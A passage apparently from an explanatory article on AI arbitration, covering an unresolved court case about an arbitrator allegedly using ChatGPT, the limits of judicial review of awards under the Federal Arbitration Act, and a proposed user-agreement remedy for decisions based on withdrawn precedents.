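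The courts have not settled the question. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the sum was too small, so it did not rule on the use of AI. For now, it is safer to have a human arbitrator make the final decision, and Evans thinks the AI Arbitrator probably meets the standard.

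This uncertainty matters more when the winner has to collect from someone who refuses to pay. A marketplace that holds the buyer's payment until the dispute is over is less affected, because it can release or refund the money without going to court.

Even when an award is enforceable, the Federal Arbitration Act does little to correct a bad precedent. Courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award. A party that lost because of a wrong precedent would therefore need a remedy from the service. The service could promise in its user agreement to disclose the precedents it uses in a case and to decide the case again if it later withdraws one of them as wrong.
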